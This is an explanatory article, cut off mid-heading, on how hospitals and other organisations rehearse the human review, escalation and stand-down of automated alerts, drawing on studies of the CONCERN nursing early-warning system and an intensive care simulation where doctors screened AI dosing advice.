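# Rehearsing human escalation and handoffs before an automated flagging system goes live

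## From automated flag to human decision, and why organisations rehearse it

An automated flagging system is software that examines a stream of cases and marks those that need human attention. The mark is called a flag, and a flag sent as a message is called an alert. Hospitals use flagging systems to pick out patients whose condition may be worsening and scans that a radiologist should read early. Schools run them on camera footage to spot guns, and AI companies run them on conversations to find users who may be planning violence. The software only marks cases, so any benefit depends on the people who receive the flags.

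Rehearsing means testing those people, and the arrangements around them, before the first live alert goes out. An organisation gives its staff invented flags, or works through them on paper or in a computer model. It looks at who reviews a flag, how long the flag waits, whom the reviewer tells, who decides, and how staff call off a false alarm.

The human response to an automated flag can matter a great deal in cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *From AUC to Action*, a letter to an emergency medicine journal, Kshatri (2026) cites a study of TREWS, an AI system that warns hospital staff of sepsis. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. The software had flagged all the patients being compared, so the difference between the groups was in how clinicians responded. Kshatri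 cautions that this is only an association, since clinicians may confirm an alert faster when the patient's condition already looks treatable.

### The path of a flag

A hypothetical patient, a woman of seventy, arrives in an emergency department at night, confused and with a fast pulse. The first step is detection. The software reads her pulse, temperature and blood results, computes a risk score and raises a flag if the score passes a threshold. It can miss her altogether, or flag her too late because a laboratory result took an hour to reach the record.

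Her flag then joins the review queue, which consists of the list of flags waiting for a person and the rule for which one staff take next. If the rule is first come, first served, she may wait behind thirty trivial cases. If flags arrive faster than staff clear them, the queue keeps growing, and at a change of shift there may be nobody watching it.

The reviewer is the person who first examines a flag and dismisses it, acts on it or passes it on. In a hospital, this might be a nurse who monitors several departments from a screen. She may dismiss a correct flag because the last twenty were wrong, which clinicians call alert fatigue. She may also believe a wrong flag, or lack the information to tell whether a flag is correct.

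If the reviewer takes the flag seriously, she contacts the originating team, the people whose patient, site, work or data triggered the flag and who must act on it or answer for it. For this patient, that is the emergency doctor and the bedside nurse. The call is a handoff, in which responsibility for a case moves from machine to person or from one person to another. It can fail if the doctor she rings went home an hour ago, or if he doesn't realise that she is handing the patient over to him and not just passing on information.

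If the doctor is busy with a car crash victim and does not pick up, the case needs escalation, which means passing it to someone with more authority, expertise or power to act. The nurse has to know how long to wait before escalating, whom to ring next, and whether that person will answer at three in the morning.

Even when an alert reaches the right person, that person may not act on it. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency department whose software warned doctors when a scan they had ordered fitted the guidelines poorly. The warnings took an average of 24 seconds of a doctor's time. Doctors changed the scan on the software's advice in 0.1 per cent of all imaging orders.

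If the woman turns out to be only dehydrated, somebody should send a stand-down message telling everyone who received the alert that it no longer holds. This step typically fails because the cancellation reaches fewer people than the alert did, so the intensive care unit keeps holding a bed for her. Missing a cancellation has different consequences when the recipients are police officers on their way to a building, who would arrive still acting on the alert.

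Kshatri lists several of these faults as ways a model with impressive test results fails in use: its alerts go to the wrong person, come too often, call for no clear action, or arrive when clinicians are already worried. He recommends that, before launch, the hospital give each alert a named recipient, an expected response and an escalation path, and agree how heavy the burden of alerts may become before it pauses or retunes the system. An exercise can check all four arrangements.

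### What tests on stored data leave out

Developers usually test a flagging system on stored records whose outcomes they know. They report its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless cases it does not flag. Many also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC), which is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

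All three numbers compare the software's flags with known outcomes, so they measure only detection. Testing on stored records involves no queues or phone calls. The records also don't show what a doctor would have done on seeing a flag, because there were no flags when the data were collected.

Even for detection, tests on stored data can overstate how well a system will perform in live use. Saleem and colleagues report that the accuracy of a tool which predicted hospital admission from nurses' notes fell from 83 to 74 per cent in live use. The AUROC of a system that guided the admission of COVID-19 patients fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on one prediction and from 0.89 to 0.80 on another. Live data are messier than archived data, and patients and working practices change.

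A separate trap lies in the rarity of true cases. What a reviewer experiences is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that turn out to be correct. It depends on sensitivity and specificity, and also on prevalence, the share of true cases among all the records:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a system with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent screens 10,000 records a day, of which 10 are true cases. It flags 9 of the true cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 9,990 harmless records, or about 100. The reviewers therefore receive about 109 flags a day, of which 9 are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 8 per cent.

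To get enough examples of a rare condition, the developers might test the same software on a dataset in which half of the 10,000 records are true cases. It would flag 4,500 of the 5,000 true cases and 50 of the 5,000 harmless ones, giving a PPV of 99 per cent. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both tests, so a reader who saw only those two figures could not tell what share of the flags sent to reviewers would be false alarms.

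At five minutes a flag, reviewing 109 flags takes about nine hours, more than eight of them spent on false ones. The organisation can reduce this work by raising the threshold. If specificity rises to 99.9 per cent while sensitivity drops to 70 per cent, the reviewers get 17 flags a day and 7 of them are correct, but the system misses three true cases instead of one. Which setting is better depends on how many reviewers there are and how they behave after a week of mostly false alarms, neither of which can be worked out from the formula. Kshatri similarly argues that a sepsis alert with a modest AUC may still be useful if it fires rarely, comes before the clinician suspects sepsis, and reliably leads to treatment.

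### Five ways to rehearse

In a silent run, engineers run the system on live data but hide its flags from the people who would act on them. This tests detection in real conditions, but nothing from the queue onwards. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review of medical prediction tools, lists missing data, delays, drift over time and the frequency of alerts as things a silent run can measure.

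A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which the responsible people talk through a scripted incident step by step, while a facilitator gives them new pieces of information, called injects, that force a decision. Participants practise judging when to escalate, act and stand down, and establishing who has the authority to do so. The exercise leaves out detection and real waiting time, and a participant who says "I would ring the duty manager" does not find out whether the number works.

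In a physical simulation, real staff act out a scenario with realistic equipment, either in a simulation room or at their workplace. Hospitals call the workplace version in situ simulation. Staff practise review, contact with the originating team, escalation and action under time pressure. The organisers script the flag, so the simulation doesn't test detection, and a session that presents one patient at a time doesn't test how staff manage a queue.

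A queue simulation is a computer model of flags arriving and reviewers working, which planners use to estimate waiting times under different staffing levels and priority rules. The protocol for *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of such methods, notes that a hospital can use them to estimate a new tool's effect on its workflow without risk to patients or disruption to services. A queue simulation represents review only as a length of time, so it leaves out what the reviewer thinks and what she says on the telephone.

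Lastly, an organisation can send test alerts through the live channel, using the same software, devices and contact lists as a real alert. It learns who received the message and how fast they acknowledged it, and it can also practise the stand-down by sending a cancellation. The alerts need clear labels, because a badly labelled test can set off a real response. But recipients of a properly labelled test only have to acknowledge it, so the exercise tests little of their judgement.

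None of the five covers the whole path, and they work best when the results of one are used in another. A silent run gives the number of flags per day that a queue simulation needs. A physical simulation gives a realistic review time. The contacts that participants name in a tabletop exercise make a sensible address list for a test alert.

The silent run is probably the easiest to arrange, since staff don't have to do anything. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and later compared them with the actual stays. Even this method lacks settled rules. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial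 intelligence*, by Tikhomirov and colleagues, notes that silent evaluation has received less attention than algorithm development or formal clinical trials. Adelaide University's statement on the review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), reports huge variation in how hospitals run such trials and what they measure.

### Latent safety threats

Hospital safety specialists call the faults that a rehearsal looks for latent safety threats. These are faults in equipment, staffing or procedure that stay hidden until circumstances expose them. For example, an on-call list with last year's phone numbers harms nobody until staff call the first doctor on it and get no answer.

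Hospital simulation programmes have the most developed practice for dealing with such threats, though it is not uniform. Washock, Nimmo and colleagues, in *Position Statement*, a guidance document from the Society for Simulation in Healthcare, report that members who ran in situ simulations knew of no industry standard for collecting, reporting or fixing the threats they found, and that a literature search found none. The document therefore makes recommendations in three tiers, from programmes with few resources to those that are part of the hospital's strategy.

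After each simulation, the facilitator asks the team whether they noticed any threats and records the answers in a central log, sorted into categories such as equipment, process, communication and environment. More advanced programmes also rank the threats. One tool that Washock and colleagues recommend is failure modes and effects analysis, in which staff score each possible failure for likelihood, severity and how easily someone would detect it, then combine the scores into a risk priority number.

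The tiers differ most in how they close a threat. Washock and colleagues give the example of a simulated emergency in which the team finds no defibrillator pads on the resuscitation trolley. In a first-tier programme, the facilitator tells the charge nurse, who replaces them, and there is no further record. In a second-tier programme, a unit manager takes responsibility and adds the pads to the daily check. In a third-tier programme, the threat goes into the hospital's safety system with a risk rating, an owner and a due date, a committee tracks it until it is resolved, and every unit adopts the same check. For serious threats, the programme then runs another simulation to test whether the fix works.

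Good evidence shows that simulation finds faults. For *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues staged unannounced cardiac arrests and found almost one system error per simulation, although they had not designed the study to look for errors. They judged that most errors harmed treatment by delaying a step, forcing a detour or causing staff to omit something. *In Situ Simulation*, a review of the method in intensive care, cites a children's hospital in Cincinnati where 64 drills uncovered 134 latent threats and gaps in knowledge.

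It is much less certain that anyone then repairs the faults. Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation*, followed 278 threats that simulation courses had uncovered in 15 New Zealand hospitals. Three months later, staff had resolved 28 per cent of them. The share was highest for equipment faults, at 48 per cent, and lowest for teamwork faults, at 12 per cent. The seriousness of a threat made no clear difference. Staff had resolved 32 per cent of the threats that the researchers rated extreme and 26 per cent of those they rated moderate, a gap that could be due to chance. The odds of resolution fell by about a fifth for every additional 100 beds in a hospital.

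Interviews with the local organisers suggest this was because people fixed problems within their own department and gave up on the rest. One organiser said that problems communicating with the blood bank had come up every time but had seemed too hard to fix. Another had written to the head of radiology about lead aprons and received no reply. At one hospital, however, raising a fault in the procedure for calling out the trauma team with the clinical board led to new training for the administrative staff who make the calls.

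Weller and colleagues obtained three-month reports from only 20 of 67 courses. If the hospitals that did not report had also fixed the least, the true rate is lower than 28 per cent. The pattern is still discouraging for anyone planning to rehearse a flagging system, because a handoff between a reviewer and another department's doctor is the kind of cross-boundary problem that hospitals left alone. A launch date may help, because managers can refuse to go live until someone has fixed the threat. Washock and colleagues cite a similar case in which simulations were used to rank the threats in new emergency care spaces before opening, and repeat simulations showed that the threats had shrunk.

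The evidence that this training improves patient care is mostly indirect. *The Impact of Multidisciplinary In Situ Simulation-Based Team Training*, a review of work in operating rooms, reports that the training improves collaboration, communication and coordination, and leaves staff better prepared for a crisis. Weller and colleagues counted resolved threats, which is more direct evidence but does not show that fewer people were harmed.

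### One simulation among twenty studies

This kind of rehearsal seems rare for AI tools, at least in published work. Saleem and colleagues searched for studies of AI decision support in emergency departments published between January 2015 and February 2025, and found 20 that reported some form of evaluation. Eight tested the tool live or prospectively, seven relied only on stored data, four gathered clinicians' views and two evaluated the tool retrospectively after launch. One used a simulation before live use. The review covers a single specialty and only published work, so hospitals may well rehearse more often than it suggests. Saleem and colleagues also did not grade the quality of the studies.

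Fujimori, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe the one simulation, a modest one, in *Acceptance, Barriers, and Facilitators to Implementing Artificial Intelligence–Based Decision Support Systems*. They had built a tool that warns emergency doctors of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery that can kill quickly and can look like something harmless. They trained it on the records of 27,550 emergency patients at a Japanese hospital, and it reached an AUROC of 0.901. It shows an alert when the estimated probability of dissection passes 9 per cent or jumps to more than four times the baseline risk, with a bar chart of the factors behind the estimate. If the estimates are accurate, about ten of every eleven patients at the 9 per cent mark do not have the disease. That threshold is defensible for a lethal condition, but it means doctors will see many false alarms.

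Fourteen physicians from two hospitals took part in the spring of 2021, eleven of them still in training. In 90-minute online video sessions, each tried the tool on short written cases that included typical and atypical presentations, then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. On a scale where 3 is neutral, they rated the tool's usefulness at 4.07 on average, but its potential to speed up their work at only 3.14 and their intention to use it in the next three months at 3.43. All fourteen thought it would fit into their routine.

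In interviews, six participants thought the alert unnecessary in typical cases, where a doctor would suspect dissection anyway, and the more experienced ones expected colleagues to grow tired of such alerts and ignore them. Two feared that an alert for one disease could bias a doctor's thinking and lead to a misdiagnosis. Another concern was that a doctor might relax because no alert had appeared. One physician worried most that the system might freeze or stop in the middle of work, and another had not understood why the alert came when it did. Only one or two participants raised several of these points, and the team that built the tool also conducted the interviews.

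The study tested little of a flag's path beyond the review step. Each physician sat alone with a screen, outside the emergency department, with no other patients waiting and nobody to telephone. The study could show that a doctor might ignore an alert, but not whether a nurse would have phoned the surgeon or what would have happened if he had not answered.

Without a rehearsal, organisations tend to learn such things after launch. Saleem and colleagues found two follow-up studies, one of which examined an alert that interrupted clinicians as they discharged patients over 65 at high risk of a fall, and prompted a referral to a specialist clinic. Interviews with 16 clinicians after the system was in use revealed complaints about the alert's timing and misconceptions about the referral. A few mock discharges before launch would plausibly have revealed both.

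## Nurses test a patient deterioration warning before launch

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) is an early warning system for hospital wards. It estimates a patient's risk of deterioration from how nurses keep the patient's records, and shows it as a green, yellow or red circle. In 2020 its developers, based mainly at Columbia University in New York and Mass General Brigham in Boston, had 17 nurses work with a mock version before the real one went live. Each session took 45 minutes and needed only laptops or tablets. The exercise tested how nurses read the flag and stopped at the point where they page the doctor.

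### From nursing records to a colour

Older warning scores, such as the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), rely on abnormal vital signs, which tend to appear late. CONCERN looks for signs that a nurse is worried, such as checking a patient more often and at unusual hours, adding comments to the readings, giving as-needed medicines, or withholding a scheduled dose.

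*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who is getting worse but whose oxygen saturation looks normal because a nurse keeps turning up the oxygen. The nurse often types a comment beside the reading. The software counts such comments over the previous 12 hours, combines them with topics from the nursing notes and the time of day, and recalculates the score every hour.

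*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), the protocol for a later trial, explains the colours. Green means low risk, yellow means increased risk without active deterioration, and red means the patient is already deteriorating. A new patient's circle stays grey until the patient has 12 hours of records. Rossetti and colleagues consider yellow the most important colour, because staff usually already know that a red patient is in trouble.

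The circle appears beside the patient's name in the electronic record, and clicking it opens a page with the contributing factors and the recent trend. CONCERN flags patients but sends no alert messages, so a change of colour helps only if somebody looks at the list.

The developers' best-known claim is that CONCERN gives 42 hours' more warning than the older scores. The figure comes from a statistical comparison in Rossetti and colleagues' modelling paper. A red circle predicted a cardiac arrest or other serious event 48 hours ahead about as well as a high MEWS or NEWS score predicted one 6 hours ahead. This comparison does not show that staff learn of each deteriorating patient 42 hours sooner.

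According to the same paper, the bedside nurse is usually aware of the risk already, since her own behaviour produces the score. Doctors stand to learn the most from a yellow circle, because they see less of the patient and seldom read the nurses' comments. A full rehearsal of CONCERN would therefore need to include a doctor.

### Forty-five minutes with a mock patient

*Designing and testing clinical simulations of an early warning system* (Kang, Rossetti and colleagues, 2024) describes six sessions. Five had a single nurse and one had a group of 12, each with their own device. Everything ran on laptops and tablets, so the sessions could take place on a ward or in a conference room, whichever suited the nurses. Fourteen of the 17 nurses had more than five years' experience, and none was in the first year of practice.

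The nurses followed slides with pictures and recorded voices through an introduction of about five minutes, a scenario of about 30 minutes and a discussion of about 10 minutes. They used a web page built from screenshots of the hospital's record system, which listed six mock patients. The researchers had run the CONCERN algorithm on de-identified data from real patients to give the circles plausible colours. The nurses could click on a circle to see what its colour was based on, as they would on the ward.

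The scenario followed one patient. In the first phase, she was stable and had no complaints, and her circle was green. In the second phase, set 18 hours later, her circle had turned yellow and she told the nurse that something was wrong, but her vital signs were still normal.

After each phase, the nurses answered questions adapted from the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Mica Endsley published in 1988. The technique divides situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around her, into three parts: perception (what she notices), comprehension (what she takes it to mean), and projection (what she expects to happen next). Kang and colleagues also used the projection questions to learn what the nurses would do.

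The division helps designers because each part calls for a different fix. If nurses fail to see that the circle has changed, the display needs improving. If they see yellow and think it means abnormal vital signs, they need training. If they understand it but do nothing, the hospital has probably not told them what it expects them to do.

In the green phase, nurses in all six sessions said the patient seemed stable, the colour fitted her chart, and she needed only routine monitoring. Answers varied more in the yellow phase. In two sessions, the nurses thought from the patient's own complaint that she was declining. In three, they took the complaint as a possible bad sign but still thought she looked stable. In the other, they opened the score breakdown and saw that colleagues had been taking her vital signs more often.

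In five of the six sessions, the nurses said they would check the patient more often, and in five they said they would page the doctor or contact the team. In one of the two sessions where the nurses judged that she was declining, they did not mention calling anyone.

Kang and colleagues conclude that changing the circle from green to yellow made nurses watch the patient more closely, as intended. Their design cannot establish this, because the patient complained at the same moment. The complaint alone might well lead an experienced nurse to watch more closely and page the doctor. The researchers could have separated the two causes by showing half the nurses the same complaint with a green circle. This would also have tested whether a green circle leads nurses to dismiss a justified worry, a risk acknowledged in the trial protocol.

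### What the developers changed

The researchers grouped the comments from the discussions into four themes: education and training, potential uses, software changes, and system sensitivity.

The nurses asked for training sessions, specially trained colleagues and materials in common areas. The team recruited volunteer nurses as "champions", who taught the others and passed their complaints back to the developers, and it produced posters and pocket cards. The nurses also saw other uses for the warning, such as helping a charge nurse assign patients. These uses varied between wards, so the team left the champions to explain which ones suited their own.

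One request under the software theme was for a pop-up or an indicator when a patient's level changed, and the developers added an indicator to the patient list. The protocol describes it as an asterisk that appears beside the circle if the colour has changed within the past hour. Clinicians had said in earlier design sessions that they did not want alarms that interrupted them, so the asterisk was a reasonable compromise, although a nurse who spends that hour at a bedside can miss it.

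The comments on sensitivity were about how many patients should show yellow. The nurses warned that they would lose trust in the system if it repeatedly gave false alarms, and the team promised to consider both statistics and human factors when setting the proportion. In one passage of the protocol, Rossetti and colleagues set the system to show 20 to 25 per cent of patients as yellow, but in another they limit yellow to 10 per cent. A doctor covering 40 patients would have eight to ten yellow patients under the first setting and four under the second. If nurses page her about each new one, as most of them said they would, she would get roughly twice as many calls under the first setting.

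The team had to make these changes quickly. Kang and colleagues say only that the sessions took place in 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic and before go-live. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system launched on eight pilot units in July 2020 and on 16 more in September 2020. If "go-live" means the pilot, the team had at most a few months between the first session and the first real patient. If it means the September launch, some sessions may have overlapped with the pilot.

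### The half of the handoff that nobody rehearsed

The nurses said that they would page the doctor, but no doctor received a page. The sessions could not show what the nurse would say, whether "she has turned yellow" would persuade a busy doctor to come, how long the doctor would take, or whom the nurse would try next if the doctor did not answer. Because the sessions were held away from live patient care, they also could not reveal most latent safety threats, such as an outdated pager number.

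Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on nurses and say the pandemic made it hard to recruit clinicians. Some doctors did see the prototype, though. Rossetti and colleagues report in their modelling paper that 17 nurses and six physicians worked through simulated cases. Neither paper describes a nurse and a doctor handling the same patient together, although one stated aim was to improve shared awareness between nurses and doctors.

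There is a case for starting with the nurses. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* divides a hospital's rapid response system into the part that detects deterioration and summons help, and the team that responds. It attributes most failures to rescue a patient to the first part, which depends on individual bedside staff. That part includes both reading a flag and calling for help, but for the call, the sessions covered only whether nurses intended to make it.

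The nurses also had just one patient to attend to. According to NENIC's *CONCERN* (2023), a set of slides from a New England nursing informatics group, a nurse on an ordinary ward at a Boston teaching hospital in 2017 had about three patients during the day and entered a data point roughly every 1.1 minutes over a 12-hour shift. The rehearsal's slides directed each nurse to the patient whose colour had changed, and she then had to say what she made of it. This tests comprehension fairly well but gives little evidence of whether a nurse with three patients would notice the change.

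The mock system also couldn't show how nurses' actions affect the score, because its colours were fixed in advance. On a real ward, a nurse who responds to yellow by taking vital signs more often adds the kind of entry that the algorithm counts. Her response could therefore help keep the circle yellow, or even turn it red, with no change in the patient. The developers would need a live or interactive version to find out how often this happens.

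### What six sessions can detect

Even for problems that the scenario could produce, six sessions is a small number. Suppose a problem arises in a share *p* of sessions, and that sessions are independent of one another. The probability that it does not arise in a given session is 1 − *p*, and the probability that it stays away for all *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of seeing it at least once is therefore:

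P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A problem that arises in 30 per cent of sessions has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of appearing at least once in six sessions. For a problem that arises in 5 per cent of sessions, the chance is 26 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶), and the team would need 32 sessions for an 80 per cent chance of seeing it.

A problem that is rare in rehearsal can still happen often in daily hospital use. If nurses across the building page doctors about ten yellow patients a day, a fault that affects 5 per cent of those pages will occur about every other day.

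By the same formula, a problem that never appears in six sessions could still have a true frequency of 39 per cent, since at that rate six sessions in a row would miss it about one time in twenty. Kang and colleagues write that they reached adequate saturation, the point at which further sessions bring up no new themes. That standard is sensible for collecting opinions about a display, but it gives little protection against uncommon failures.

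The effective value of *n* is probably between six and 17. If all 17 nurses had worked alone, *n* would be 17 and the chance of catching the 5 per cent problem would be 58 per cent. But 12 of them sat in one room and shared a discussion of about ten minutes, or 50 seconds each. Kang and colleagues found that the group talked freely and built on one another's comments. That helps a group generate suggestions, but one person's confident answer can hide several others' confusion.

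All these figures assume that the scenario can produce the problem and that the observers would recognise it. In every session, *p* was zero for an unanswered page, so running more of the same sessions would not have revealed one.

### What users said after launch

From December 2020, Schwartz and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and nine doctors and other prescribers who had worked with CONCERN for one to six months. Some of the answers matched the rehearsal. Users trusted the colour more when it agreed with their own impression of the patient, much as the nurses in the rehearsal had predicted in their comments on false alarms.

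The rehearsal had correctly identified the need for training, but training remained patchy despite the posters and champions. Some users understood the system poorly, and a few complained that nobody had taught them about it. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the pandemic was partly to blame, since it limited in-person teaching and added to staff workload.

Some nurses had also changed how they kept records, or said they would, to make the colour match their own view of the patient. One thought she might be entering her data in the wrong boxes, because her worry was not showing up in the score. The developers had designed CONCERN to work from ordinary records without adding paperwork, so this behaviour threatens both the model's accuracy and the promise of no extra work. The rehearsal could not have revealed it, because nurses in the mock sessions had no records to keep.

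A physician assistant said that colleagues noticed the colours but "don't really talk about it", because the colours did not always match the patient's condition. This is a serious complaint about a system meant to start a conversation between nurses and doctors. Some users also wanted a definite instruction, such as what to do once the score passed a certain level, but CONCERN did not provide one. If a doctor had taken part in the rehearsal, the lack of an agreed response might have come up as soon as the nurse paged and the doctor asked what she wanted done.

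In interviews, users said they expected to rely on such a system most at night, when they cover more patients and know them less well, and when they are new to the job. The mock sessions had no night scenario and included no first-year nurses.

The 17 participants were volunteers, 14 of them from one hospital, and they knew the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team. Their views show that the problems existed, but not how common they were.

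### The randomised trial

The developers later tested CONCERN in a large trial, published in April 2025. According to NEJM Journal Watch, it covered about 60,000 admissions in 74 units of two health systems. The researchers randomised whole hospital units, so either all the staff on a ward saw the colours or none did. In-hospital mortality was 0.55 per cent in the units with CONCERN and 0.95 per cent in the others, a difference of one death for every 250 patients.

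Columbia University's project web page, *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, reports a 35.6 per cent reduction in the risk of death. This is the reduction in risk at any given moment of the stay, so it does not equal the simple ratio of the two percentages. Hospital stays were 11.2 per cent shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5 per cent lower. The risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9 per cent higher.

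In *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, Casey (2025) interprets the extra transfers as timely escalation. The article comes from a university that helped develop CONCERN, but the lower mortality makes this interpretation plausible. The extra transfers also mean more work for intensive care, and Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for other clinicians, advises hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting such a system. A rehearsal that ends when the nurse intends to page a doctor cannot reveal a shortage of beds later in the process.

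The trial offers some reassurance about how doctors respond to the warnings, which the rehearsal left out. A ward nurse cannot normally move a patient to intensive care by herself, so the rise in transfers suggests that doctors responded to yellow and red patients, at least often enough to make a difference. Speed seems to have mattered too. Columbia University summarises a later analysis of 54 patients who developed sepsis and whose score had changed before an unplanned transfer. Those who moved to intensive care sooner after the change were less likely to die, and every patient who moved more than 36 hours after it died. The analysis was small and retrospective, and the patients who moved late may have differed in other ways, but a rehearsal with doctors could begin to measure the time between flag and transfer.

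This evidence does not show that the rehearsal saved lives, because no unit in the trial used a version developed without it. According to Veeva's copy of the trial registration, CONCERN also ran in the control units in silent mode, so the trial compared visible colours with hidden ones. Both groups of units had the same software, shaped by the same 17 nurses. The protocol provided for training staff in the units that would see the colours, so the benefit may come partly from the training. It also allowed the developers to revise the system between phases of the trial using live data, so the version that produced the final results may have differed from the one the nurses tried.

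To measure what a rehearsal adds, researchers would have to launch the same system in some hospitals after a rehearsal and in others without one. Deaths would be a poor outcome to measure, because they are rare and a better asterisk or pocket card would prevent few of them. A rehearsal would more readily change the time from a yellow circle to a doctor's visit and the share of patients with a yellow circle whom nobody called about.

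## Intensive care doctors face unsafe AI advice in a simulated ward

The nurses who rehearsed CONCERN saw only plausible colours and had no colleague to argue with. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Imperial College London in which 38 intensive care physicians made 228 simulated decisions. They worked at a mock bedside with a nurse in the room, and received computer advice that was sometimes dangerous. The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones.

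The system recommended drug doses for a patient the doctor was already treating and did not flag cases, so the study did not test detection or the review queue. But the doctor, like a reviewer, had to accept the system's output, reject it or escalate, and the researchers measured how well doctors made that choice.

### Six patients with sepsis

Doctors treat the falling blood pressure caused by sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can kill, and nobody has established the best dose for a given patient.

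Each doctor saw six simulated patients, one after another. They could examine a mannequin, read a paper chart and a handover note, watch a vital signs monitor and question the bedside nurse. The same researcher played the nurse every time and gave standard answers. The doctor then prescribed a dose of each drug for the next hour and said whether they would like a senior colleague's support (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves).

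Next, a large screen showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor answered the same questions again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them to the patient automatically. This question distinguishes advice that a doctor merely disagrees with from advice they consider dangerous to the patient.

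The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe so that the doctor would begin with some trust in the system. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One was a dramatic increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

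### What the doctors stopped

Of the 228 recommendations, 76 were unsafe and 152 were safe. The percentages correspond to 63 unsafe recommendations stopped and 44 safe ones.

The abstract gives a higher figure, that 92 per cent of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. That figure is a share of decisions rather than clinicians, and it includes seven cases in which the doctor did not stop the advice but did ask for a senior opinion. In the remaining six cases, the doctor neither stopped the advice nor asked anyone about it.

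Some of the disagreement may be reasonable. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, reports that when the researchers tried the cases on doctors from their own group, those doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93 per cent of the time. The participants' own first prescriptions also varied widely for the same patient. A doctor who stopped a "safe" dose may therefore have had good reason to prefer another.

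Advice can also influence a doctor who doesn't follow it. The doctors changed at least one dose in 46 per cent of cases after seeing the screen. The researchers measured the pull of the advice as:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (AI's dose − initial dose)

A value of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it in full. If a doctor first planned a vasopressor dose of 0.10 units, saw a recommendation of 0.50 and settled on 0.18, the influence would be 0.2. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in this measure between safe and unsafe advice, but the same influence moves a dose further when the advice is extreme. The average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to be the ones who asked for help.

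### Asking a senior colleague

Junior doctors, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion 70 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for seniors. Juniors stopped 79 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83 per cent. Counting requests for help as well raises the figures to 94 per cent for juniors and 91 per cent for seniors. Neither gap is statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that escalation can make up for inexperience.

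It only does so if the senior colleague answers and gives the right advice, and the simulation tested neither. Participants said they would like support but didn't telephone anyone, and the researchers assumed the senior would probably reject the unsafe dose. The seniors who took part let 17 per cent of such doses through. If the colleague on the telephone did equally badly, about one of the seven escalated cases would still end in unsafe treatment, and the 92 per cent would fall to roughly 91. It would fall further if the colleague were asleep or busy with another patient.

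The doctors became more cautious after unsafe advice. They wanted help in 40 per cent of cases before seeing any recommendation, 57 per cent after an unsafe one and 36 per cent after a safe one. But asking for help had no downside for them in the simulation. On a real night shift, junior doctors have to decide whether a doubt is worth waking someone for, so they would probably ask less often.

Stopping safe advice also has drawbacks. If the AI's dose is better than the doctor's own, the patient loses the benefit. Even if it is no better, the doctor has wasted time on a needless check. How much these drawbacks matter depends heavily on how often the advice is unsafe, for the same reason that positive predictive value depends on prevalence.

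In the simulation, 59 per cent of the recommendations that doctors stopped were unsafe, a share that was so high because a third of all the recommendations were unsafe. A real system should make extreme errors far less often. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested a real sepsis model, the AI Clinician, for four kinds of hazardous dosing, such as giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure. On stored patient records, the model recommended hazardous dosing in about 2 per cent of decisions, slightly less often than the doctors had.

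Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and that doctors stop the same shares of safe and unsafe recommendations as in the simulation. They would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones, so only 6 per cent of the stops would prevent an unsafe dose. They would also ask for help about 364 times, 11 of them about unsafe advice. A consultant who receives these calls might start to assume that the advice is fine.

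### Where the doctors looked

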